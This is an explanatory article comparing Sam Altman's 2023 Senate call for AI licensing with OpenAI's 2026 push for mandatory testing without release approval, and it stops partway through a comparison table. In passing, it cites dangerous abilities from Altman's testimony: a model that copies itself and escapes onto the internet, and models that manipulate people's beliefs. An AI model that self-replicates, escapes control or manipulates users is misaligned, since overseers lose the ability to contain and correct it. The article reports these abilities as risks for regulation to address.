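# Sam Altman on AI licensing and release approvals, 2023 to 2026

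## What is the difference between testing, approving and licensing an AI model?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI is one of the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked for a federal agency that would license powerful AI models. In early June 2026 he was in Washington to ask lawmakers to give the government more money for testing and to reject proposals that would require developers to get its approval before releasing a model.

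Altman made the 2023 request in public testimony to senators, and Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records his answers to their questions. The 2026 request instead became public through a company statement, reported by Reuters on 3 June in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026), and a policy paper, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Altman also made his case in private meetings with House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Senator Bernie Sanders and others, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

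In the policy paper, OpenAI also asked Congress to make government testing of the most capable models compulsory, so the two requests may not be a simple reversal. Testing, approval and licensing give a government different powers, and how far Altman moved depends on which of them he wanted at each date. The table ranks five forms of oversight from least to most government power over a release.

| Form | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | If the model does badly |
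|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government about the model | The developer | The government has no test result and no power to act on one |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; the developer may decline the test | The developer | The tester reports what it found, and the developer may release anyway |
| Mandatory evaluation | Submit the model for testing before release | The developer | The tester reports and may recommend fixes, and the developer may release anyway |
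| Release approval | Wait until the government agrees to the release of that model | The government | The model stays unreleased |
| Licence | Hold a government permission to build or release models | The government, which can refuse or withdraw the permission | The developer may lose the permission, and with it the right to carry on |

The ranking is rough. Registration is compulsory, but voluntary testing reveals far more about a model than a registration form does. An agency that gave every applicant a licence would restrain developers less than a strict approval rule would. Independent audits, in which an outside organisation checks whether a developer meets its safety obligations, don't have their own row because a legislature can add them to any of the five.

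### Registration and voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required something close to registration. Developers had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under such a rule, officials learn who is building which models, but they learn whether a model is dangerous only to the extent that the developer has found out and tells them.

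In the United States, the job of testing AI models falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented the change as a break with regulation imposed under the guise of national security.

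CAISI's work changed less than its name. Lutnick's list of tasks still had it evaluating AI systems for national security risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also had CAISI assessing foreign AI systems and arguing against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the renaming a further sign that the Trump administration put innovation first. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says CAISI was "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump", a generous description given that the renaming had just removed "safety" from its title. Nothing on Lutnick's list gives CAISI the power to make a company submit a model or to stop a release.

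CAISI therefore tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed up in August 2024, when the office still had its old name. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and in May 2026 it added those three companies. The newer agreements cover tests both before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions make the tests more informative, because a released model may refuse to help design a pathogen, and a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the model could have helped.

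The law requires nothing further of the developer if the tests go badly. Companies need not change their products in response to CAISI's findings, and Altman did not want this to change, according to another version of the Reuters story (Rozen, 2026).

On 2 June 2026, the day before OpenAI's statement, President Trump signed an executive order that stayed within the same limits. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, the order asks developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before full release, but they may refuse. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* that the order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. But an executive order cannot stop Congress from passing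 such requirements, and Altman took his request to Congress.

Companies can face pressure to comply with a system that is voluntary in law. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners that the government had approved, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No statute obliged OpenAI to agree, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. A formally voluntary system can therefore restrict a release even if lawmakers never voted for a power to do so.

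### Mandatory evaluation

Under mandatory evaluation, the developer cannot decline the test but still decides whether to release the model. In an example from OpenAI's 2026 paper, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the expertise and capacity. CAISI would recommend fixes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

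A requirement of this kind works through publicity. If a company releases a model despite a bad report, its customers, its insurers, the courts and Congress will know, so it may prefer to fix the problem first. It is hard to know in advance how strong that pressure would be. It also depends on there being a report, and in OpenAI's version a developer could release without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded in *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, its markup of the paper, that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. If CAISI had too few staff to finish an evaluation, the developer would only have to wait for the deadline to pass.

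Press accounts of Altman's visit tended to omit this middle form. The Next Web, for example, described him as trying to keep a voluntary review from turning into "a mandatory licence", but OpenAI's paper proposed a compulsory test with no veto attached. In June 2026, then, Altman opposed a government power to withhold permission, not oversight or compulsion in general.

### Release approval and licences

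Drug regulation is a familiar example of release approval. A manufacturer may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, asked for a similar safety review before any AI system was widely released.

A legislature can also let the government veto releases without requiring its approval for each one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the government block models it judged unsafe. The two designs differ most when the agency does nothing. If the law requires approval, a slow or understaffed agency holds up every release, which hurts developers. The same agency would let every release through if it could only object, leaving the public to bear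 the risk. Much of the dispute over approval rules is about which of those errors is worse, and the answer depends partly on how competent one expects the agency to be.

Any rule that applies to individual models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers revise their models often, and OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions early and adjusting the safeguards based on what it learns from their use. Requiring approval for every revision would slow that practice considerably, but if no revision needed approval, a developer could get a modest system approved and then improve it well beyond what the agency reviewed.

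A licence reaches further because it can apply before there is anything to release. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI licensing to the licensing of nuclear power plants, which nobody in the United States may build without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A licence to develop AI works the same way. It covers training, so it applies even to a model that a company keeps for its own use. A licence to release does not cover such a model, even if the company is using it to speed up its own research into more capable AI.

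Permission can also apply either to a single model or to a company's work as a whole. If an agency refuses to approve one model, the developer can still sell its other products. Withdrawing a licence that covers all of a company's work could close the business. Graham saw that threat as the purpose of licensing, and asked Altman whether the chance of being "taken out of business" would not be an incentive to do things right. Altman replied that an agency should clearly have that power.

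Altman's 2023 answers mixed licensing with release approval. When Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write, Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He then added "specific tests that a model has to pass" before deployment, which would amount to release approval if the government set the tests and judged the results. "Effort" could mean a company, a project or a single training run, and the licensing system would differ depending on which he meant.

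### Which models a rule covers

Laws and proposals of this kind generally apply only to models above a threshold. Altman described the two main ways to set one when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him at the same hearing what the law should cover. He said the easiest would be to use the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he considered harder to define but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that can help create novel biological agents.

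Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which models to regulate, because it is easy to measure. It is counted in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. A licence to develop a model therefore almost has to rely on computing power, at least at first, while a rule about release can wait for test results. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework in the United States set its threshold at 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, so a fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading models would come to cover many.

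A fixed threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), some models that take a lot of computation to train pose little danger, while some that take much less may be very dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Altman told Ossoff in 2023 that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. By December 2026, models were already falling below it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as its chief science officer disclosed in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power.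 Another commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, a licensing agency with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered several models at or near the frontier.

Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The month before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies use it, with other measurements, to set limits on themselves. Loss tracks the model more closely than computing power does, but it leaves out what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage the model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, which are among the most important for a safety rule to cover.

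One difficulty with measuring abilities directly is that somebody must test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it. The June 2026 executive order takes this approach for cyber operations. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as the law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model with modest hacking skills but dangerous knowledge of biology could fall below that level. Because the process is classified, outsiders will struggle to check whether the agencies have set the level sensibly.

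## What did Altman ask the Senate for in May 2023?

Altman presented his proposal to the Senate three times. He submitted a prepared statement for the hearing on 16 May 2023, answered senators' questions that morning alongside two other witnesses, and on 22 June sent written replies to further questions from four senators. The three versions differed mainly in how much he committed to.

In his prepared statement, Altman wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial level of capability. Registration alone, which this wording allowed, would have left the decision to release with the developer. In his spoken opening statement he dropped registration and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).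 Both versions covered development as well as release, but in both he asked the government only to consider the idea.

He was firmer under questioning. When Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence, Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a new agency to oversee its work.

### The three-part answer to Senator Kennedy

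Altman gave the most detailed version of his request in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who sounded wary of regulating at all. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone, intentionally or not. He then asked each witness to name, in plain English and without "concepts", two or three rules they would adopt if they were king or queen for a day.

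Altman proposed three measures. The first two were a licensing agency and tests before release, focused on dangerous abilities. Under the third, experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether a model met the safety standards.

Altman gave the example of a model that can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and offered to send Kennedy a long list of other dangerous abilities. Kennedy then asked in writing for the evaluations OpenAI used and for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. The reply, in Altman (2023), *Questions for the Record*, mostly described how OpenAI made its own decisions. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, while small changes to an existing model got only some of the usual tests. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risky category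 that the model should refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough to go ahead. For the dangerous abilities themselves, Altman referred Kennedy to the GPT-4 System Card, where OpenAI had reported its testing of that model.

A regulator could not have turned this into a set of pass marks because, as Altman acknowledged, researchers at OpenAI and its competitors were still working out standard tests for dangerous abilities. His second rule depended on such tests. An agency that licensed models in 2023 would have had to write the standards first or rely on each company's judgement of its own models, which was already roughly the practice.

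He also wanted some standards to apply earlier than release. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong approach, because nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He said the important things were audits, red teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass "before training", though he didn't explain how a model could be tested before it was trained.

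Altman's proposal for independent audits got the least attention. He wanted auditors to be able to report whether a model met a stated threshold, including its percentage score on a particular question. Earlier in the hearing, he had welcomed a suggestion from the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, that independent laboratories produce something like nutrition labels for AI models. Altman did not say who would choose or pay the auditors, or whether a bad audit would stop a model's release.

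### Why he wanted licences

Altman gave his clearest reason for licensing in reply to Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover a technology with so many uses, and she pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He did not know how long that would take, but he thought AGI should be treated as seriously as other very powerful technologies.

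He was vaguer about the danger. Marcus remarked that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear, and Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said that the AI industry might "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". In his exchanges with Kennedy and Ossoff, he named self-replication, manipulation and biological agents, but did not explain how any of them would lead to a catastrophe or how likely that was.

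Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, worried that an American agency would have no authority over systems built abroad. Altman replied that the United States should act first and then press for global standards. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, as a precedent. He also thought the United States had leverage, because training a leading model takes advanced chips that few companies make.

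At the same hearing, Altman defended OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment. He told Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. Releasing weak systems first, he argued, gave people and institutions time to learn what rules they needed. This is somewhat at odds with a demand for tests before release, but the two are compatible if the threshold for testing is high enough that weak models can be released early and only strong ones have to wait.

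### The exemptions and the missing threshold

Altman wanted the burden of regulation to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He told Ossoff that a new law should not hold back smaller companies, individual researchers or open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. They might still need some rules, since a smaller model can also do great harm, but intense licensing would begin with more powerful models. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the risks of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American companies enough for China or somebody else to overtake them, and might impose costs that OpenAI could bear but a start-up could not.

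Altman volunteered the exemptions, which is some evidence against the later charge that OpenAI wanted licensing to protect it from competitors. But a start-up that was exempt because its models were weak would lose the exemption once they matched OpenAI's. It would then need the same licence, and would probably have fewer lawyers and safety staff to help it get one. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey was already worried that a handful of companies would control the technology. Altman told him that few companies could afford to build the leading models anyway, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely.

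All of this depended on the threshold, which Altman didn't settle. He first offered to send Ossoff a considered answer later, and gave his two examples, manipulation and biological agents, only when Ossoff pressed him. The manipulation example is hard to reconcile with his statement to Hirono that licensing was not for the models of 2023. He had told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was already one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. If the models of 2023 could do this, a threshold based on persuasion might have covered them. Perhaps he had a much stronger ability in mind, but he did not say how strong. The biological example raises the same difficulty, because a model can give a little help with making biological agents or a lot.

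In his written answers five weeks later, Altman still did not specify the threshold. He listed "precisely how to define such models" among the many open questions, along with how to spare smaller firms from unnecessary regulation. He also had not said what an agency could do about an open-source model above the threshold. A company that loses its licence can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

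Altman's written answers were firmer than his prepared statement, which had only asked the government to consider licensing or registration. He now wrote that OpenAI supported "the development of registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He suggested that licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before release and keep it secure from theft. But his answers about regulation were weaker than his testimony, because they did not mention a new agency or the power to withdraw a licence, the parts of the proposal that had most interested Graham. He also saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies, including on testing before release, until Congress passed a law.

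### What the other two witnesses wanted

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called precision regulation. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that could hurt people most, and companies would have to assess and disclose how their systems performed in those uses. For example, if a campaign or an election office used an algorithm, the public should know what data it relied on and how well it worked.

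Montgomery did not think this required a new agency. Existing regulators could act within their own fields, and she did not want Congress to spend its time building an agency while AI was already causing harm. Graham found this baffling because everyone agreed the technology was so powerful. She conceded that some tools might need a licence, and later told Booker she could imagine needing a specialised agency. Hirono raised a harder problem for her approach, which was that regulators cannot easily sort general-purpose models by use, since the same model can write a joke for one user and help another deceive voters. Altman's proposal avoided this problem by judging models on what they could do, but it needed a threshold to work.

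Gary Marcus agreed with Altman about licensing and wanted more of it, and sooner. He proposed a cabinet-level organisation in the United States and an international agency. He also proposed a safety review like the one for drugs, in which a developer would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. The agency would continue to monitor products after release and could order their withdrawal.

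Marcus tied the need for review to the size of the audience. He was most worried about companies releasing systems to something like 100 million people without any outside review, and he was content for research and smaller releases to continue. A popular chatbot of 2023 could have met that test even if its model fell far below any threshold Altman had in mind. The rule would also have been easier to apply, because counting users is simpler than measuring a model's ability to manipulate them. But it would not have covered a dangerous model that had few users or that a company kept to itself.

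### How the senators received it

Durbin called the hearing historic. He could not remember large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He contrasted this with the early years of social media, when Congress had kept out of the way and, in his view, come to regret it. Several of his colleagues made the same comparison. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and remove licences. Welch, who had sponsored a bill for a digital commission the year before, said Congress could never keep up with the technology by itself and "absolutely" had to have an agency.

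Others grew more doubtful as they considered how an agency would work. Blumenthal had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. He also recalled industries that had supported rules in general and then opposed every actual rule, although he believed the witnesses were sincere.

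Hawley thought American agencies usually ended up serving the companies they were supposed to watch, and he expected an AI agency to do the same. Marcus had made a related point to Welch, that heavy rules can keep out small companies while doing little to change how large ones behave. An exchange between Kennedy and Altman showed how easily an agency might start to come under the industry's influence. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

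As an alternative, Hawley suggested that Congress let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company in federal court, so that the threat of huge damages would restrain companies in place of a regulator. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out, but noted that a case can take a decade or more. Altman seemed surprised by the question because he thought people could already sue, but he agreed that clearer laws would be good. He was more guarded in his written answers. He wanted responsibility shared among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, and he warned that very strict liability could lead companies to censor their models' output.

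Licensing can prevent an injury, whereas a lawsuit normally follows one, when a court can do little about the kind of catastrophe Altman had in mind. But liability may well have been the more practical remedy for the harms that most of the senators asked about, such as false election information, harm to children and the use of artists' work. For much of the hearing, senators asked about products already on sale, while Altman asked for licensing of models that nobody had built. Near the end, he said that Congress should also spend time on the risks of more capable systems.

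On the day of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules for AI. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) put election integrity and company liability, but not licensing, in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*. Even so, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their own licensing framework later that year.

### "Governance of superintelligence"

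Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, discussed AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

They wanted an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, for systems of this kind. It would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict how widely a company released them. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year, or that governments might merge their efforts into one project. Companies could begin by adopting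 parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

The power to restrict release is stronger than mandatory evaluation and could amount to a veto. But the authority would not have used it on the products OpenAI was selling. Altman and his co-founders wanted to let companies and open-source projects build models below a significant threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They wrote that the risks of current systems were in line with those of other internet technologies.

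This was consistent with what Altman had told Hirono about current models, but the emphasis had changed. He had presented licensing to the senators as the answer to growing risk. Here a licence appeared only as a burden that most developers should be spared, leaving the reader to infer that the rest might need one. The threshold also seems to have risen. A model that could help somebody create a new biological agent would have needed a licence under his answer to Ossoff, and a model can have that ability long before it becomes a superintelligence. The co-founders gave no computing-power figure or list of abilities, so the exact gap between the two thresholds is unknown.

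### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a white paper with 24 authors, treats the subject in more detail. OpenAI published a page for it on its website on 6 July. Four of the authors had an OpenAI affiliation, and others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. According to a note at the front, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer. The paper therefore shows what OpenAI's policy staff were working on but does not commit the company.

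The paper seems to have shaped what Altman told the Senate. In his written answers of 22 June, he defended licensing by citing air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and the paper lists the same four industries in the same order. He also said the models to license were those likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe", which is close to one of the paper's suggested definitions. The same people probably worked on the paper and the written answers.

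Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons frontier models might need rules of their own. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, including after release, when users find new ways to get more out of a model. Safeguards against misuse can fail. And a model can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation, after which no regulator can control who has it. They concluded that companies' own efforts would not be enough and governments would need safety standards, information about what developers were doing and a way to make them comply.

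Licensing was one such means. A government could start by encouraging voluntary certification. If that was too weak, it could give a supervisory authority the power to investigate developers, name those that broke the standards, fine them and in serious cases bar them from the market. Licensing applies before any violation, so Anderljung and colleagues reserved it for the most dangerous work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

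The paper presented licences as something that might become warranted, which was a weaker commitment than Altman's. He had told the Senate in June that OpenAI supported licensing requirements for the most capable future models, and he had not made that support conditional on lighter measures first proving inadequate.

The paper describes what a licence would cover more thoroughly than Altman did. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval, and the developer would have to keep meeting the safety standards to retain it. The paper also supports licensing development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use a new model internally first. The United States already regulates some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can fly, and most people who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins must register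 and accept inspections. Similarly, a developer might have to show that it could protect a model from theft and had assessed the risks before it began training. These requirements are examples of what Altman's standards for a model before training could include. Another could be the paper's suggestion that developers use small versions of a planned model to predict what the full one will be able to do.

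Anderljung and colleagues did not settle on a threshold either. They wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply to them, but nobody could reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities that early. Their example was a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of computing power, which perhaps no model had reached by then, and they suggested that a formula could lower it as algorithms improved. Another option was to regulate only models expected to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. That would keep the rules up to date, but a model can look weaker than its predecessor by the usual measures and still be more dangerous because of a new algorithm or better data. They called none of their approaches fully satisfying, and they disagreed among themselves about whether the definition should mention danger or only work at the frontier of capability.

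They also took the senators' doubts about an agency seriously. They hoped careful design would limit the risks, and urged governments to invest early in technical staff, standards and tests. A regulator without enough expert staff would depend on the companies for information and could end up serving them. Licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and a government might abuse its control over which models people could build and use. Developers might move to countries with looser rules, although a country could discourage this by applying its rules to any model offered to people there.

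## What did he ask lawmakers for in June 2026, and how does it differ?

Altman did not testify when he visited Washington in June 2026, so there is no transcript of his requests like the one from 2023. He made a few public remarks, his company issued a statement and a policy paper, and unnamed people told reporters what he was saying in private. Only the company and the unnamed people said he opposed release approvals.

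### The visit and the statement

Altman visited the building site of a large data centre in Michigan on Monday 1 June and was on Capitol Hill by Wednesday. He met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, as well as Johnson, Schumer and Sanders. Semafor reported that he was also due to meet Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that his meetings with the Trump administration included one with Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser.

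Altman requested the meeting with Sanders, which was mostly about who should own AI companies. Sanders wanted the public to hold half their stock. People familiar with the conversation told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman liked the general idea but could not support a 50% share. On the record, Altman said only that the conversation was "great" and that the two "obviously don't agree on everything".

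His other public remarks that week supported oversight. On 1 June he told CNBC (2026) that countries could reasonably compete over the economic benefits of AI but should not treat loss of control, cybersecurity and biosecurity as a race. He cited the IAEA as a precedent, as he had in 2023. The next day he wrote on social media that Trump's executive order "gets the balance right". OpenAI and other companies had worked with the White House on that order, according to a report in The Hill cited in UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026). On his way into Jeffries's office, Altman told Semafor that lawmakers could reconcile the order with OpenAI's recommendations. None of these remarks addressed release approvals.

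The opposition to approvals and the request for more testing money came from an OpenAI statement that Rozen reported for Reuters. The company wanted the Commerce Department to add scientists with expertise in subjects including cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The Next Web gave much the same account of Altman's message but attributed it to "people familiar" with it. There is no reason to think Altman disagreed with his company, but the arguments he used in private are mostly unknown. Johnson did tell CNBC that they had discussed a "light touch" framework that would prevent some harms.

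OpenAI also wanted a different agency to do the testing. Trump's order gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Lehane also wanted clear criteria for which models would get closer scrutiny.

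### How much testing the government could do

CAISI had a small budget in June 2026. Congress had given it up to $10 million for the fiscal year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought its operating budget to about $15 million, according to the think tank IFP. Its British counterpart had about eight times CAISI's yearly allocation, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

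On the centre's careers page, NIST describes the teams as small but gives no headcount. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for a little over 40 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or outside contractors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described a widespread view that CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including a former head of model alignment at OpenAI.

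By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With the three new agreements it announced that day, it could test models from five leading developers. Staff from other agencies could join the evaluations, and the agreements allowed for tests in classified facilities.

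Altman's request for money was not very controversial. Kratsios had already told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration was asking Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the next fiscal year, while proposing to cut NIST as a whole from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

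OpenAI's policy paper asked for "sufficient funding" but did not say how much more the centre needed. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, close to what the administration had requested, and that doing everything the administration had assigned to it would take $84 million. A bipartisan draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

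The centre had other problems besides money. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). In June the press reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue, arguing that open results helped the whole field (Budd, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart still released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But by November, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. The administration had also renamed it again.

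### What OpenAI's blueprint proposed

OpenAI dated its policy blueprint 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. In the accompanying announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI called the order "another important step forward". In the blueprint, OpenAI went further than the order by asking Congress to create legal duties.

The first step was to build up CAISI. OpenAI wanted Congress to make the centre permanent by statute and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. National security agencies would lend staff and data, and CAISI would get access to computers that could run classified tests.

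Evaluation would become mandatory once CAISI was ready for it. Each evaluation would examine what a model could do, how well the safeguards worked, and how much risk remained despite them. The law would set thresholds for when a new version needed another evaluation, so that small updates could go out without one.

CAISI would have no veto, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed the statutory deadline. OpenAI did not propose a length for the deadline.

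Like The Next Web, SiliconANGLE overlooked the mandatory part of this plan. It presented OpenAI's disagreement with the White House as mainly about which agency should do the testing. Semafor did report that OpenAI's recommendations included mandatory review.

Under the blueprint, testing would stay voluntary until CAISI was ready, so the accounts that left out the legal duty to test were closer to the truth about the short term. OpenAI did not say when CAISI would be ready, how readiness would be measured or who would decide. If Congress never funded the centre properly, the duty might never begin. Even so, lawmakers who adopted OpenAI's proposal would have had to write the duty into the bill.

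OpenAI based other duties on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It called this approach reverse federalism, because states would pass similar laws first and Congress would then adopt them nationally. Companies would have to test their own models for severe risks, publish their safety policies and protect unreleased models from theft. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as dangerous behaviour by a released model. Employees who reported serious dangers would be protected from retaliation.

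Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they had followed the safety rules and their own published policies. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out separate technical assessments of the powerful models a company was using internally, including any it never released. They would also assess its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI thought recursive self-improvement might become the most important safety problem of the coming decade. The assessments would inform the government but would not let it stop a company from using a model internally.

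In return, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still pass laws on other subjects, such as electricity, the environment and the protection of young people.

The blueprint also proposed banning federal use of frontier AI that had not been through a "recognized safety evaluation". Agencies could not run such systems on government devices or buy products that relied on them for sensitive work. A system that had been through the evaluation would be exempt from the ban, whatever the result. OpenAI wrote that evaluations would help ensure systems used in government met appropriate standards, so it may have assumed that agencies would read the results, but it did not propose a minimum score.

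### The two proposals compared

The table sets Altman's 2023 proposal, as he put it to the Senate, beside OpenAI's 2026 blueprint.

| | Altman's proposal, 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a capability threshold, with lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source projects | Developers of the most capable models, with an annual audit for the large ones |
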